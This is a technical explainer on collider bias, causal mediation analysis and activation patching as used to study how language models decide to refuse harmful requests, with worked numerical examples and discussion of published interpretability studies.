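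**Filtering or balancing the sample by outcome.** In the example, the model refuses 75% of prompts. If a researcher builds a sample with equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, H and W have a correlation of +0.25 in that sample. Balancing leaves the outcome contrast unchanged, but it distorts associations between components. Joad and colleagues built a test set with 50 prompts from each of the four groups. Correlating components across that set would have this problem, but they did not do so.

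Researchers can also introduce collider bias by filtering on something that refusal causes, most often a judge's label. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a judge model often missed implicit refusals, such as a response explaining that the context was too unclear to decide. If a judge misses 20% of refusals at random and never labels an answer as a refusal, H and W have a correlation of +0.33 among prompts labelled "complied", entirely because of the mislabelled refusals. With perfect labels, both components would be inactive on all of these prompts, so there would be no variation to correlate.

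Randomised experiments can also have this bias. Hernán and colleagues point out that people can drop out of a randomised trial for reasons related to both the treatment and their health, which biases a comparison of those who remain. Suppose a researcher removes H on a randomly chosen half of runs, and W is active on 50% of the runs in each half. Among the runs that end in refusal, W is active on 67% with H intact and 100% with H removed. A researcher who examined only the refusals could mistake this difference for evidence that W compensates for the loss of H.

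Filtering before the intervention is safer. If a researcher selects prompts that the model refuses and then runs each one with and without H, both sets of runs contain the same prompts. This makes the comparison fair, although its result applies only to such prompts.

### The sign and size of the bias

Let $r_{hw}$ be the refusal rate when H has the value $h$ and W has the value $w$. If H and W are independent over all prompts, Nguyen and colleagues show that their odds ratio among refused prompts is

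$$\frac{r_{00}\,r_{11}}{r_{10}\,r_{01}}.$$

A value below 1 means a negative association, a value above 1 means a positive one, and 1 means no bias. For complied prompts, replace each refusal rate with the corresponding compliance rate. In the table below, H and W are again independent and each active on half of prompts:

| Refusal rate with neither, one and both active | Correlation among refused prompts | Correlation among complied prompts |
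|---|---|---|
| **0%, 100%, 100%** | −0.50 | Undefined |
| **0%, 0%, 100%** | Undefined | −0.50 |
| **10%, 10%, 90%** | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| **10%, 30%, 90%** | 0 | −0.31 |
| **0%, 80%, 96%** | −0.45 | 0 |

The correlation is undefined where neither component varies within the group. In the third row, the model rarely refuses unless both components are active, so they tend to be active together among refusals. Berkson's hospital example is similar, because having both diseases raised the chance of admission by more than their separate effects would suggest.

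In the last row, each component has its own 80% chance of causing a refusal. The model answers a prompt only if neither component causes a refusal, and the probability of this is the product of the two separate probabilities, so the components remain unrelated among the prompts it answers. Hernán and colleagues describe a medical equivalent in which tumours and heart attacks kill people through separate mechanisms. The causes of tumours and the causes of heart attacks are then unrelated among survivors but related among the dead. Conditioning on a collider always creates an association at one or more of its values, so a researcher who finds no bias in one outcome group cannot assume that the other is free of it.

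The bias is small when the filter removes few prompts. If either component is enough for refusal and each is active on a share $p$ of prompts, their correlation among refusals is $-(1-p)$. This is −0.1 when each is active on 90% of prompts and −0.9 when each is active on 10%. The bias also shrinks if one component has little effect on refusal, or if the measured activation tracks the true cause imperfectly. For example, if readings of H and W are each independently wrong on a random 10% of prompts, the correlation of −0.5 between the components becomes −0.31 between the readings.

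Real components are unlikely to be independent even before filtering, because harmful requests often contain alarming words. In that case, filtering multiplies the original odds ratio by the factor the formula gives. Suppose the odds ratio is 4 over all prompts, and the model refuses 5% of prompts with neither component active, 80% with one and 95% with both. Among refusals, the odds ratio is 4 × (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.3, so the association changes from clearly positive to clearly negative. Among complied prompts it is about 4.8, close to the original.

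Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that selection can substantially influence associations in large population studies. Researchers often assume that it has little influence on associations, even if it distorts averages.

Selection can also change an effect without any collider, as *Invited Commentary* (2017) explains. In the original example, switching H on makes the model refuse prompts without a trigger word, which it would otherwise answer, but has no effect on prompts with one. The average effect on the refusal rate is 50 percentage points. Restricting the sample to prompts without trigger words raises it to 100 points, though H and W remain independent and the analysis does not condition on refusal.

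### Harmful prompts that the model answered

Researchers may study only the harmful prompts that a model answered, to see whether it detected the harm. This sample conditions on refusal because it excludes the prompts the model refused, not because it is restricted to harmful prompts.

Suppose half of a set of harmful prompts have a reassuring frame, such as a claim that the request is for a novel. The frame makes the model less likely to recognise harm strongly, lowering the share of prompts on which it does so from 75% to 25%. The model refuses only when recognition is strong and there is no frame:

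| Share with strong harm recognition | All harmful prompts | Answered harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **With the frame** | 25% | 25% |
| **Without the frame** | 75% | 0% |

Among answered prompts, the frame appears to increase harm recognition, the opposite of its real effect. This is because the model refused every unframed prompt that it strongly recognised as harmful, which removed those prompts from the sample. The researcher could still correctly report that the model sometimes answers despite strong harm recognition, since one such prompt is enough to show this. But the researcher would be wrong to treat the difference between framed and unframed answered prompts as an effect of the frame.

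### Attention heads among refused prompts

A researcher might try to map a refusal circuit by correlating the activations of attention heads across refused prompts. If any one active head is enough to cause refusal, heads that are independent across all prompts will be negatively correlated across the refused ones. This bias shrinks as the number of such heads grows. If each head is active on half of prompts, the correlation is −0.5 for two heads, −0.17 for three and −0.03 for five, because with more heads the model refuses nearly every prompt and conditioning on refusal excludes few of them.

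A negative correlation among refusals can also arise without collider bias. For example, one head might respond to weapons and another to fraud, and few requests involve both. These heads would also be negatively correlated over all prompts, whereas a correlation due purely to collider bias would disappear there. Conversely, two heads that work together could appear uncorrelated among refusals if collider bias cancelled their positive correlation.

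### An activation that two components feed

Colliders can also occur inside the model, well before it refuses. Suppose two independent attention heads, A and B, each add some amount along the same direction of the residual stream, and let S be the total along that direction. A researcher wants to know whether A and B are directly linked, so they control for S:

```
A ──> S <── B
```

If S = A + B, then among prompts with the same S, any increase in A comes with an equal decrease in B, so their correlation is −1. If other components add independent variation with $k$ times the variance of each head, the correlation after controlling for S is $-1/(1+k)$, which is −0.5 when $k$ is 1 and about −0.03 when $k$ is 30.

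Neuroscientists face the same problem when they infer connections between brain regions. Lim, Radicchi and colleagues (2019), in *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity in a two-layer multiplex network*, note that controlling for other regions removes many indirect connections but can create a false one between two regions that both influence a third. They used a method that shrinks weak connections towards zero, which they say partly solves the problem.

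S may be a mediator on one path and a collider on another. Suppose A affects refusal only through S, while B affects it both through S and by a separate route. Controlling for S blocks A's effect. It also makes A and B negatively correlated, so A may appear to reduce refusal. Overwriting S with a fixed value leaves A and B independent, so it does not create this bias.

### Has anyone measured this bias in refusal studies?

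The refusal examples above are calculations from assumed graphs, not measurements of real models. They show where collider bias could arise, but none of the refusal studies described so far measured it, so those studies don't show how much it has affected published results.

Related research on language models provides limited evidence. Pan and Pan measured the effect of keeping only correctly answered problems. They considered a collider as one possible explanation, since a model can reach a correct answer either by its written reasoning or by a shortcut. But they detected no shortcut use in their main runs, and say that these runs do not support attributing the effect to a collider. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) describes how selecting texts for a training dataset could link gender to otherwise unrelated variables. That concerns what a model learns, rather than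 how researchers choose prompts when they study refusal.

### Checking for collider bias

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis on all four groups together, in their original proportions before any filtering by outcome. Calculating a separate correlation within each group would not help, because each group contains only one outcome. If a negative correlation among refusals disappears when all prompts are included, collider bias is a likely explanation.

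The weighting that corrects a balanced sample can also help when only refusals are available, if the researcher knows how likely each kind of prompt was to produce a refusal. A refusal that had a 25% chance of occurring would count four times. But weighting fails if some kinds of prompt never lead to refusal, like the prompts with neither feature in the first example, because the sample contains none of them to weight.

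A stronger check is to vary one cause and observe the other. The researcher can add or remove a trigger word while keeping the request equally harmful, or set H directly and record W later in the same run. They must analyse every run, including those in which the outcome changed. If W stays the same, H does not inhibit it and W is not a backup that responds to the loss of H.

Researchers can also simulate the graph they suspect. They estimate how often each combination of H and W occurs across all prompts and how often the model refuses each combination, then calculate the association that filtering alone would produce. With the rates in the earlier example and no arrow between H and W, the odds ratio among refusals would be 0.3, so finding 0.3 in the real data would not be evidence that H inhibits W. An odds ratio of 0.05 would mean that the simulation was wrong, but it would not show whether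 the simulation omitted inhibition, omitted another cause of refusal, or used poor estimates of the refusal rates.

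## Mediation analysis and the direct and indirect effects of a prompt

A harmful request can make a model refuse by changing component M, by changing other parts of the model, or both. Mediation analysis separates the part of the prompt's effect that passes through M from the part that does not. Robins and Greenland began the formal study of this problem in epidemiology with *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) supplied definitions that researchers later applied to language models.

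### Four effects of changing a prompt

Suppose a researcher changes a harmless prompt ($x = 0$) to a harmful one ($x = 1$) and records a refusal score Y, a number that rises as refusal becomes likelier. M is 0 on the harmless prompt and 2 on the harmful one, and the score is

$$Y = 3x + M + 2xM.$$

The term $3x$ stands for every route that bypasses M. Because of the term $2xM$, each unit of M adds 3 points when the rest of the model is processing the harmful prompt and 1 point when it is processing the harmless one.

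Write $M(x')$ for the value of M on prompt $x'$. Then $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the score when the model reads prompt $x$ but M has the value it would have had on prompt $x'$. If $x$ and $x'$ are the same, this is an ordinary run. If they differ, it is a nested outcome, with one "what if" inside another. The example has two ordinary runs and two nested outcomes:

| | M as on the harmless prompt (0) | M as on the harmful prompt (2) |
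|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompt** | 0 | 2 |
| **Harmful prompt** | 3 | 9 |

The four effects are differences between scores:

| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | $Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$ | 9 |
| **Controlled direct, with M held at $m$** | $Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)$ | $3 + 2m$ |
| **Natural direct** | $Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$ | 3 |
| **Natural indirect** | $Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$ | 2 |

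The controlled direct effect is 3 with M held at 0 and 7 with M held at 2. This effect would be useful to a developer who planned to fix M at one value for every prompt. The natural direct effect holds M at the value the harmless prompt gives it. With a single pair of prompts, it equals the controlled direct effect at $m = M(0)$. With many pairs, the two can differ because $M(0)$ varies across prompts while $m$ is fixed.

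There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding M constant blocks the route through M and leaves the other routes open. Pearl instead leaves $x$ at its original value and changes M to the value it would have taken under the new value of $x$. In his hiring example, the direct effect of sex is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as women's. The indirect effect is the change if men acquired women's qualifications and employers still treated them as men.

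### Why the indirect effect depends on the baseline

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 5, but the total effect is 9. The other 4 points come from an interaction that appears only when M is high and the rest of the model is also processing a harmful prompt.

If we start from the harmful run, the indirect effect includes these points. Changing M from 2 to 0 while keeping the prompt harmful lowers the score from 9 to 3, so the indirect effect is 6. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) show in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that the total effect always equals the indirect effect at one baseline plus the direct effect at the other. Here, the total effect of 9 is either 6 + 3 or 2 + 7.

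Any claim about "the share mediated" should therefore state its baseline. M mediates 22% of the total effect if the researcher starts from the harmless run and 67% if they start from the harmful one. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much refusal M can produce by itself, and the second measures how much the model would lose without M's response to harm. If the score were simply $3x + M$, the total effect would be 5 and the indirect effect would be 2 from either baseline.

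Interaction between a treatment and a mediator can account for the treatment's entire effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because that effect is measured with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is none. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the patient recovers when treated, and measuring the indirect effect from the treated state would attribute the whole recovery to aspirin. The both-heads model, which refuses only if heads A and B are both active, has the same structure.

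The names of these effects vary. Some later writers call Pearl's natural indirect effect, which is 2 in the example, the pure indirect effect, and some of them use "natural indirect effect" for the effect that is 6. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead uses "direct effect" for what a component's own output contributes to the final prediction, and "indirect effect" for the component's influence through later layers. In Pearl's terms, both belong to the prompt's indirect effect through that component.

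### Why a difference in means gives no indirect effect

M mediates the effect of harmful prompts only if the prompts change M and that change in M changes the output. Recorded activations can show only the first of these.

In the example, M differs by 2 between the two prompts. A second model with the same values of M but the score $Y = 9x$ would give the same recordings on both prompts, yet its indirect effect would be zero from either baseline.

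When the score changes in proportion to M, the indirect effect is the product of the two links:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \big(M(1) - M(0)\big) \times (\text{points of Y per unit of M}).$$

This gives 2 × 1 = 2 from the harmless run and 2 × 3 = 6 from the harmful one. The first result equals the difference in M only because each unit of M happens to add one point in the harmless run.

If the relation isn't proportional, the indirect effect can be zero even when both links exist. Suppose M affects the score only when M exceeds 5, and the harmful prompt raises M from 0 to 2. The prompt then has no effect on the score through M. A researcher who causes refusal by forcing M up to 10 has shown that M can cause refusal, but not that harmful prompts cause refusal through M.

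Even the first link requires an input contrast, not an outcome contrast, and harmful and harmless prompts that are otherwise comparable.

### Why mediation is hard to study in people

Imai and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The original researchers suspected that the second report would reduce tolerance for the Klan by making students care more about public order.

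Students who saw the public-order report rated public order as more important (5.43 against 4.75) and were less tolerant of the Klan (2.59 against 3.13, though this difference could be due to chance). The first difference resembles a difference in means, and the second resembles a total effect. They don't show that concern about public order reduced tolerance, because the researchers randomised the reports but not the students' attitudes. Conservative students, for example, might care more about public order and also be more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever report they saw.

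To estimate the indirect effect from such data, Imai and colleagues assume sequential ignorability. Let X be the condition a person receives and C the person's characteristics before the experiment. With $\perp$ meaning "is statistically independent of", the assumption is

$$\{Y(x', m),\, M(x)\} \perp X \mid C \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y(x', m) \perp M(x) \mid X = x,\, C.$$

The first part is that, among people with the same characteristics, the condition they receive is unrelated to how they would respond. Random assignment guarantees this. The second part is that, among people with the same characteristics and the same condition, the mediator is as good as random. Every value of the mediator must also be possible in both conditions.

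Random assignment of the news reports does not guarantee the second part, and researchers cannot test it with the data. If the report changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome, such as a student's anger, adjusting for it does not make the second part hold. Researchers would then need a further assumption, for instance that the direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders.

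Setting the mediator directly would help, but it would not reveal the nested outcome $Y(1, M(0))$. To observe that outcome, a researcher must show a student the public-order report while giving them exactly the attitude they would have had after the free-speech report, and nobody knows what that attitude would have been. Robins and Greenland found that direct and indirect effects cannot be separated without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each person receives both conditions in turn. If the exposure and mediator interact, randomising both the exposure and a treatment that blocks the mediator's effects is not enough to separate them.

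Epidemiologists call nested outcomes cross-world counterfactuals because they combine values from two conditions that a person cannot be in at once. Naimi and colleagues (2014) review a long dispute over how to interpret effects that depend on these counterfactuals. Some statisticians are uncomfortable drawing conclusions about quantities that nobody can observe.

### What changes in a network

In a language model, a researcher can observe all four scores in the example. They run the harmless and harmful prompts, saving M each time, then run each prompt again with M overwritten by the value saved from the other. This swap is called activation patching, and the two patched runs give the nested outcomes, 2 and 3.

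Estimating these effects does not require assuming sequential ignorability. Earlier parts of the model may influence both M and the output, but in the extra runs they no longer determine M. Researchers also don't have to infer what M would have been on the other prompt, because they have recorded it. If Y is a score computed from the model's probabilities, random sampling of the reply doesn't affect it.

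Mediation analysis also assumes that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value was produced. This assumption can fail for people, who might respond differently to an attitude they formed themselves than to one an experimenter induced. The assumption holds exactly for an activation, because later layers receive the same numbers either way.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this method to language model research in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After the words "The nurse said that", the small model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

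The study used 2,873 examples, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the model had learned the association between professions and gender in training. To find the direct effect, the researchers changed "nurse" to "man" and held a neuron at its original value. To find the neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the value it had when the word was "man". Doing this to about 4% of the neurons produced as large an effect as doing it to all of them.

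For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", replaced "she" with "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of all 144, and most of the first few selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many heads reduced the effect, so a group selected from those that increased it could match the total before it included every head that mattered. The match therefore doesn't show that the other 134 heads did nothing.

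The size of these effects also depends on which examples were selected. For the main results on attention heads, Vig and colleagues dropped examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. This left 87 of 160 examples for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

In the experiments on heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a nonlinear model. They showed that the effects add up if there is no interaction, meaning that a head's indirect effect is the same from either baseline. When they plotted the two indirect effects against each other for every head and example, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04, close to the expected 1. But the line explained only 78% of the variation, so the match was better on average than in individual cases.

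### Later work on indirect effects

*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), reports that the indirect effect has since become a common measure of a component's importance. The term has also broadened, and the survey uses it for the change in output after any patch or ablation, whatever value the researcher inserts.

Measuring Pearl's indirect effect of changing the prompt requires setting M to the value it takes on the other prompt. In the refusal example, setting M to zero on the harmful prompt gives the same 6 points only because M is zero on the harmless prompt. If M were 1 on the harmless prompt, setting it to zero on the harmful prompt would still lower the score by 6 points, but the indirect effect from the harmful run would be 3 points.

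*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses average activations to find heads that help a model complete patterns such as "hot, cold; big, small". For each head, it takes the average activation over intact patterns, inserts it into a prompt with a scrambled pattern, and measures the rise in the probability of the right answer. The head's score is the average of this rise over many datasets.

The approximate agreement between baselines that Vig and colleagues found does not hold generally. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by their indirect effects from each baseline. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differed in one word. The correlation fell to about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar prompts, and to as low as 0.15 and 0.10 on those two tasks in larger models.

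They explain this by showing that the interaction depends on how much changing the prompt moves the component, how much it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how strongly later layers combine the two. In the refusal example, these are 2, 1 and 2, and their product is the missing 4 points. Both movements are small when the prompts are similar, which would explain why swapping "she" for "he" produced little interaction.

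None of the five tasks involved refusal. A request for help with a crime and a question about the benefits of college differ in far more than one word, so interactions could be large in studies that compare such prompts. Researchers could easily check this by reporting the indirect effect from both baselines.

### What computing the effects doesn't settle

Each effect is defined for a change from one prompt to another, not for the harmful prompt alone. If the researcher chooses a different harmless prompt, with an alarming word that raises M to 1, the total effect in the same model falls from 9 to 8, and the indirect effects fall from 2 and 6 to 1 and 3. Vig and colleagues' change from "nurse" to "man" likewise removes the profession as well as adding information about gender.

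Almost anything between the prompt and the output can be a mediator, so only a theory of what is happening can justify choosing a particular component. Imai and colleagues give the example of parents who sign a form about the risks of a flu vaccine before their child receives it. A virologist would choose antibodies as the mediator, but a social scientist might choose the signature, since learning about the risks could discourage parents from returning for a second dose.

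A large indirect effect is less informative when the component is larger. Vig and colleagues set all the neurons at the profession word, which was equivalent to changing the word and so reproduced the total effect by definition. With small components, the problem is knowing what their values represent. Mueller and colleagues ask in their survey whether a model's refusal is mediated by a concept of toxicity or by something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. An activation could have the same indirect effect in either case.

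The indirect effects of individual components may not add up to the total effect. If M affects refusal only by changing a later component, the two may each have an indirect effect of 2 points, but adding them would count the same 2 points twice. Redundancy also makes individual effects misleading. In the either-head model, which refuses if head A or head B is active, each head accounts for the entire total effect when measured from the harmless run and none of it when measured from the harmful run, so their shares add up to 200% or 0%.

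Real models show similar problems. In Vig and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while setting all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another. Part of the gap may come from measuring proportional changes, which multiply. If ten neurons each multiply a ratio by 1.6, their separate effects of 0.6 add up to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by about 110. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would add, with no interaction.

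Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the activations of more components can even reduce the effect. They studied 26 heads that help GPT-2 small choose the correct one of two names. Replacing the activations of these heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name by about 4.7 points, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Neither baseline was enough to identify every important head. Backup heads had small effects in the intact run (the equivalent of the harmful run), where the heads they stand in for were still working. Heads that depend on others had almost no effect when switched on alone.

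In studies of people, researchers seldom check the overlap condition for mediators, according to Chatton and colleagues. A network will produce a score for any values a researcher inserts, so the score doesn't show whether real prompts ever produce those values. In the refusal example, M equals 2 on the harmful prompt, but perhaps no real prompt combines M = 2 with an otherwise harmless state. The nested outcome of 2 would then describe how the model behaves in a state it never reaches without intervention.

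An average of activations may not match the activations on any prompt. Mueller cites an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, where the activations never are.

**How far an average applies to new prompts.** An average effect can hide large differences between prompts, and it changes with the mix of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the total effect averaged 129 for professions that people associate with women and 15 for those they associate with men, so the overall average of 112 mostly reflects the first group. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which a result should carry over to other prompts. For refusal, these conditions would include the kinds of harm, the phrasing and the languages in the prompts that produced the average.

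## Activation patching between refused and complied prompts

A comparison of activations can show that a component differs between refused and answered prompts. Activation patching tests whether that difference matters, by giving the component the value it had on the other prompt. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a prompt that the model refuses, a similar one that it answers, and a component to test.
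2. Run the refused prompt (the donor), saving the component's activation and a refusal score.
3. Run the answered prompt (the recipient) and record its refusal score.
4. Run the recipient again, but replace the component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers respond.
5. Compare the new refusal score with the first two.

The refusal score is often a logit difference. A logit is the raw number that a model gives each possible next token before converting them all into probabilities. Subtracting one logit from another gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. A researcher might take the logit of "I", which opens many refusals, and subtract the logit of "Here", which might open an answer.

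Much current practice follows Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, who divide the change in the logit difference by the gap between the two ordinary runs:

$$s = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{recipient}}}{Y_{\text{donor}} - Y_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose the refusal score is 4 on the donor, −6 on the recipient and −1 after the patch. Then $s = 5/10$, so the patch closes half the gap. The model would still most likely answer, but the odds against the refusal token have fallen from about 400:1 to about 2.7:1.

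This fraction is the indirect effect through the component divided by the total effect of changing the prompt. It is unreliable when the model responds similarly to both prompts. If the total effect is only 0.2, a trivial change of 0.1 counts as 50%.

### Patching in each direction

Copying activations from the refused run into the answered run tests whether they are sufficient for refusal, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit to show that the two directions also reveal different parts of a model. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize".

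Copying activations from a run on random words into the intact run breaks the completion, whether the patch is at the head, the neuron or the words themselves. Copying intact activations into the random-word run restores the completion only when the patch is at the neuron. That patch is enough because the neuron's saved activation already contains the results of everything before it.

Patching activations from a refused run into an answered run therefore biases scores toward late components. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer gives a score of exactly 1 in any model, because the model computes the next token from that activation alone.

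In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) patched the residual stream layer by layer in three models, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They used three methods to train each model to refuse: training on example responses, on examples that included safety reasoning, and on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The effect peaked in late layers in every case, which is little evidence of where the decision to refuse occurs. The results for single components are more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention head in layer 30 had the dominant effect (−0.33) after training on example responses, while an MLP in layer 31 had the dominant effect (+0.90) after training with reasoning. A component that matters in one version of a model may therefore matter much less in another.

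### Following a single path

Path patching changes only what one later component receives, whereas an ordinary patch can affect every later component. To test the path from component A to component B, a researcher reruns the recipient prompt and replaces A's usual output with its donor output only in B's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, this means subtracting A's usual output from B's input and adding A's donor output.

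Suppose that in one model, component A affects refusal only by activating component B, which adds 4 points to the refusal score. In another model, A adds 2 points directly and also activates B, which adds 2 more. Patching A raises the score by 4 points in both models, but patching only the direct path from A to the output raises it by 0 in the first and 2 in the second. In mediation analysis terms, path patching splits the indirect effect through A into the part that passes through B and the part that does not.

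### What the donor activation brings with it

The patched run and the ordinary recipient run use the same prompt and compute the same values up to the patch. Anything in the recipient prompt that affects both the component and refusal is therefore the same in both runs and cannot explain the change in output. In the earlier example, the component that responds to commands but has no effect on refusal had an outcome contrast of 0.6, but its patching score would be 0.

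But the donor activation can carry anything that the model has recorded about the donor prompt. Suppose the donor is a command about violence and the recipient is a question about computing. The two activations may differ in phrasing, topic and harmfulness:

$$h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}} = f_{\text{phrasing}} + t_{\text{topic}} + g_{\text{harm}}$$

If phrasing adds 1 point to the refusal score, topic adds 4 and harmfulness adds nothing, the patch raises the score by 5. A model in which harmfulness adds all 5 points would give the same result. In both models, the patch shows that the activation affects refusal, but not which part of the activation does so. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists patching correlated variables together as one of the main risks of activation patching.

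Researchers can choose donors to separate these influences. Heimersheim and Nanda take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Activations from the same sentence in Italian show where the model represents the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" show where it represents the landmark. For refusal, the recipient could be the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?":

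| Donor prompt | What differs from the recipient |
|---|---|
| "How do I kill a person?" | Harm and topic |
| A harmful question about computers | Mainly harm |
| "How do I stop a Python process?" | The alarming word |
| "Explain how to kill a Python process." | Phrasing |

The model will probably answer the last two donor prompts, which leaves almost no gap in refusal score to divide by, so the researcher would report the raw change in score. If the change in phrasing raised the refusal score as much as the first donor did, harm would not be needed to explain the first donor's effect.

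Patching also misses components that respond to both prompts in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two sentences about the countries led by Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that detect a political leader. Similarly, refusal might depend on a component that detects requests addressed to an assistant, but swapping its activation between two such requests would change nothing.

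Part of a patching effect may not depend on the donor's content. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) patched Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that the model had answered wrongly. Activations from a matched question corrected 57.1% of the answers, while activations from a randomly chosen question corrected 31.0%. Because every answer started out wrong, any disturbance that flipped one counted as a success. The matched donor's specific contribution is therefore closer to the difference between the two rates, about 26 percentage points, than to the full 57.1%.

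### Detection heads and refusal heads in six models

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) used patching to test whether some attention heads detect harm and pass this information to others that produce refusals. The two prompts in each of their 51 pairs differed very little, as in a pair of questions about how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items.

They defined detection heads as those that, at the last token of the prompt, attended more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. To find refusal heads, they averaged the residual stream over the model's responses to harmful prompts and subtracted the same average for harmless prompts. Refusal heads were those whose output pointed most strongly in the resulting direction.

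Removing the detection heads had weakened the refusal heads' output along this direction. Chu and colleagues then swapped the detection heads' output between the two prompts in each pair, to check whether some shared earlier cause could explain the connection. The table shows how much of the gap in the refusal heads' output each swap accounted for:

| Model | Harmless output into harmful run | Harmful output into harmless run |
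|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |

Chu and colleagues are right that a shared earlier cause cannot explain these effects, because the swap changed nothing before the detection heads. In five of the models, the detection heads' output clearly affects the refusal heads. Llama-3 is the exception, and they suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or partly bypassed. They also note that its gap was much smaller, which also makes its percentages less reliable.

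The figures also suggest that the detection heads are not the only route to refusal. In Llama-2, their harmful output alone reproduced 65.5% of the gap, but replacing their output on a harmful prompt with the harmless output still left 69.7% of it. These shares add up to 135%, and the total exceeds 100% in all six models. Overlapping causes would produce such totals, as in the either-head model, where each head can cause refusal without the other.

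It is less clear whether the pathway is direct. Chu and colleagues also identify "safety neurons" that they believe carry the signal between the two sets of heads. If those neurons could respond to the swap, the effect may have passed through them, and finding out would require path patching.

Whether the word "harmful" belongs in the heads' name depends on the prompt pairs. Because each pair differs by very few words, sentence structure and length cannot explain the effect. But replacing "bomb" with "model" also changes the topic and removes an alarming word. Chu and colleagues chose heads that attend to the changed word, so those heads would be expected to carry information about it, whether or not that information concerned harm. None of the four conditions they report for the patching experiment swaps the output of other heads, although they did use randomly chosen heads as a control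 when removing components.

They tried to rule out other explanations by comparing how strongly the detection heads responded to different kinds of prompt. In the three models they compared, the signal was roughly three to four times as strong on harmful prompts as on harmless prompts designed to look harmful. It was weak on difficult maths and knowledge questions, so the heads do not simply respond to difficulty. In Guanaco and Qwen3, however, harmless prompts that looked harmful produced a stronger signal than neutral ones (0.082 against 0.049 in Qwen3), so the appearance of harm may affect the signal. The comparison also relies on recorded activations from different datasets, so other differences between the datasets could confound it. Patching in the detection heads' output from a harmless prompt with an alarming word would be a better test.

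Chu and colleagues found nearly the same refusal heads when they repeated the search on random 80% samples of the pairs. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few pairs, but it may not hold for other styles of prompt, because every sample shares the same style. The patching experiment measured the refusal heads' output, not whether the model refused, so a swap could close a third of the gap in output between refused and complied prompts without changing any response.

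### Choices that change the result

Zhang and Nanda showed that the components that seem important can depend on how researchers change the prompt. One method adds random noise to the vectors for key words, and another replaces those words with similar ones. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect of patching MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

They suspected that noise puts the model in an abnormal state. Their evidence came from GPT-2 small, which completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain heads copy the correct name. These heads gave it 58% of their attention on intact sentences, but split their attention almost evenly between the two names (26% and 21%) when noise was added. Restoring a set of earlier heads fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name when words had been replaced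 (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it when noise had been added (0.49). Adding noise to a harmful request would not turn it into a harmless one, so replacing words is the better choice for studying refusal.

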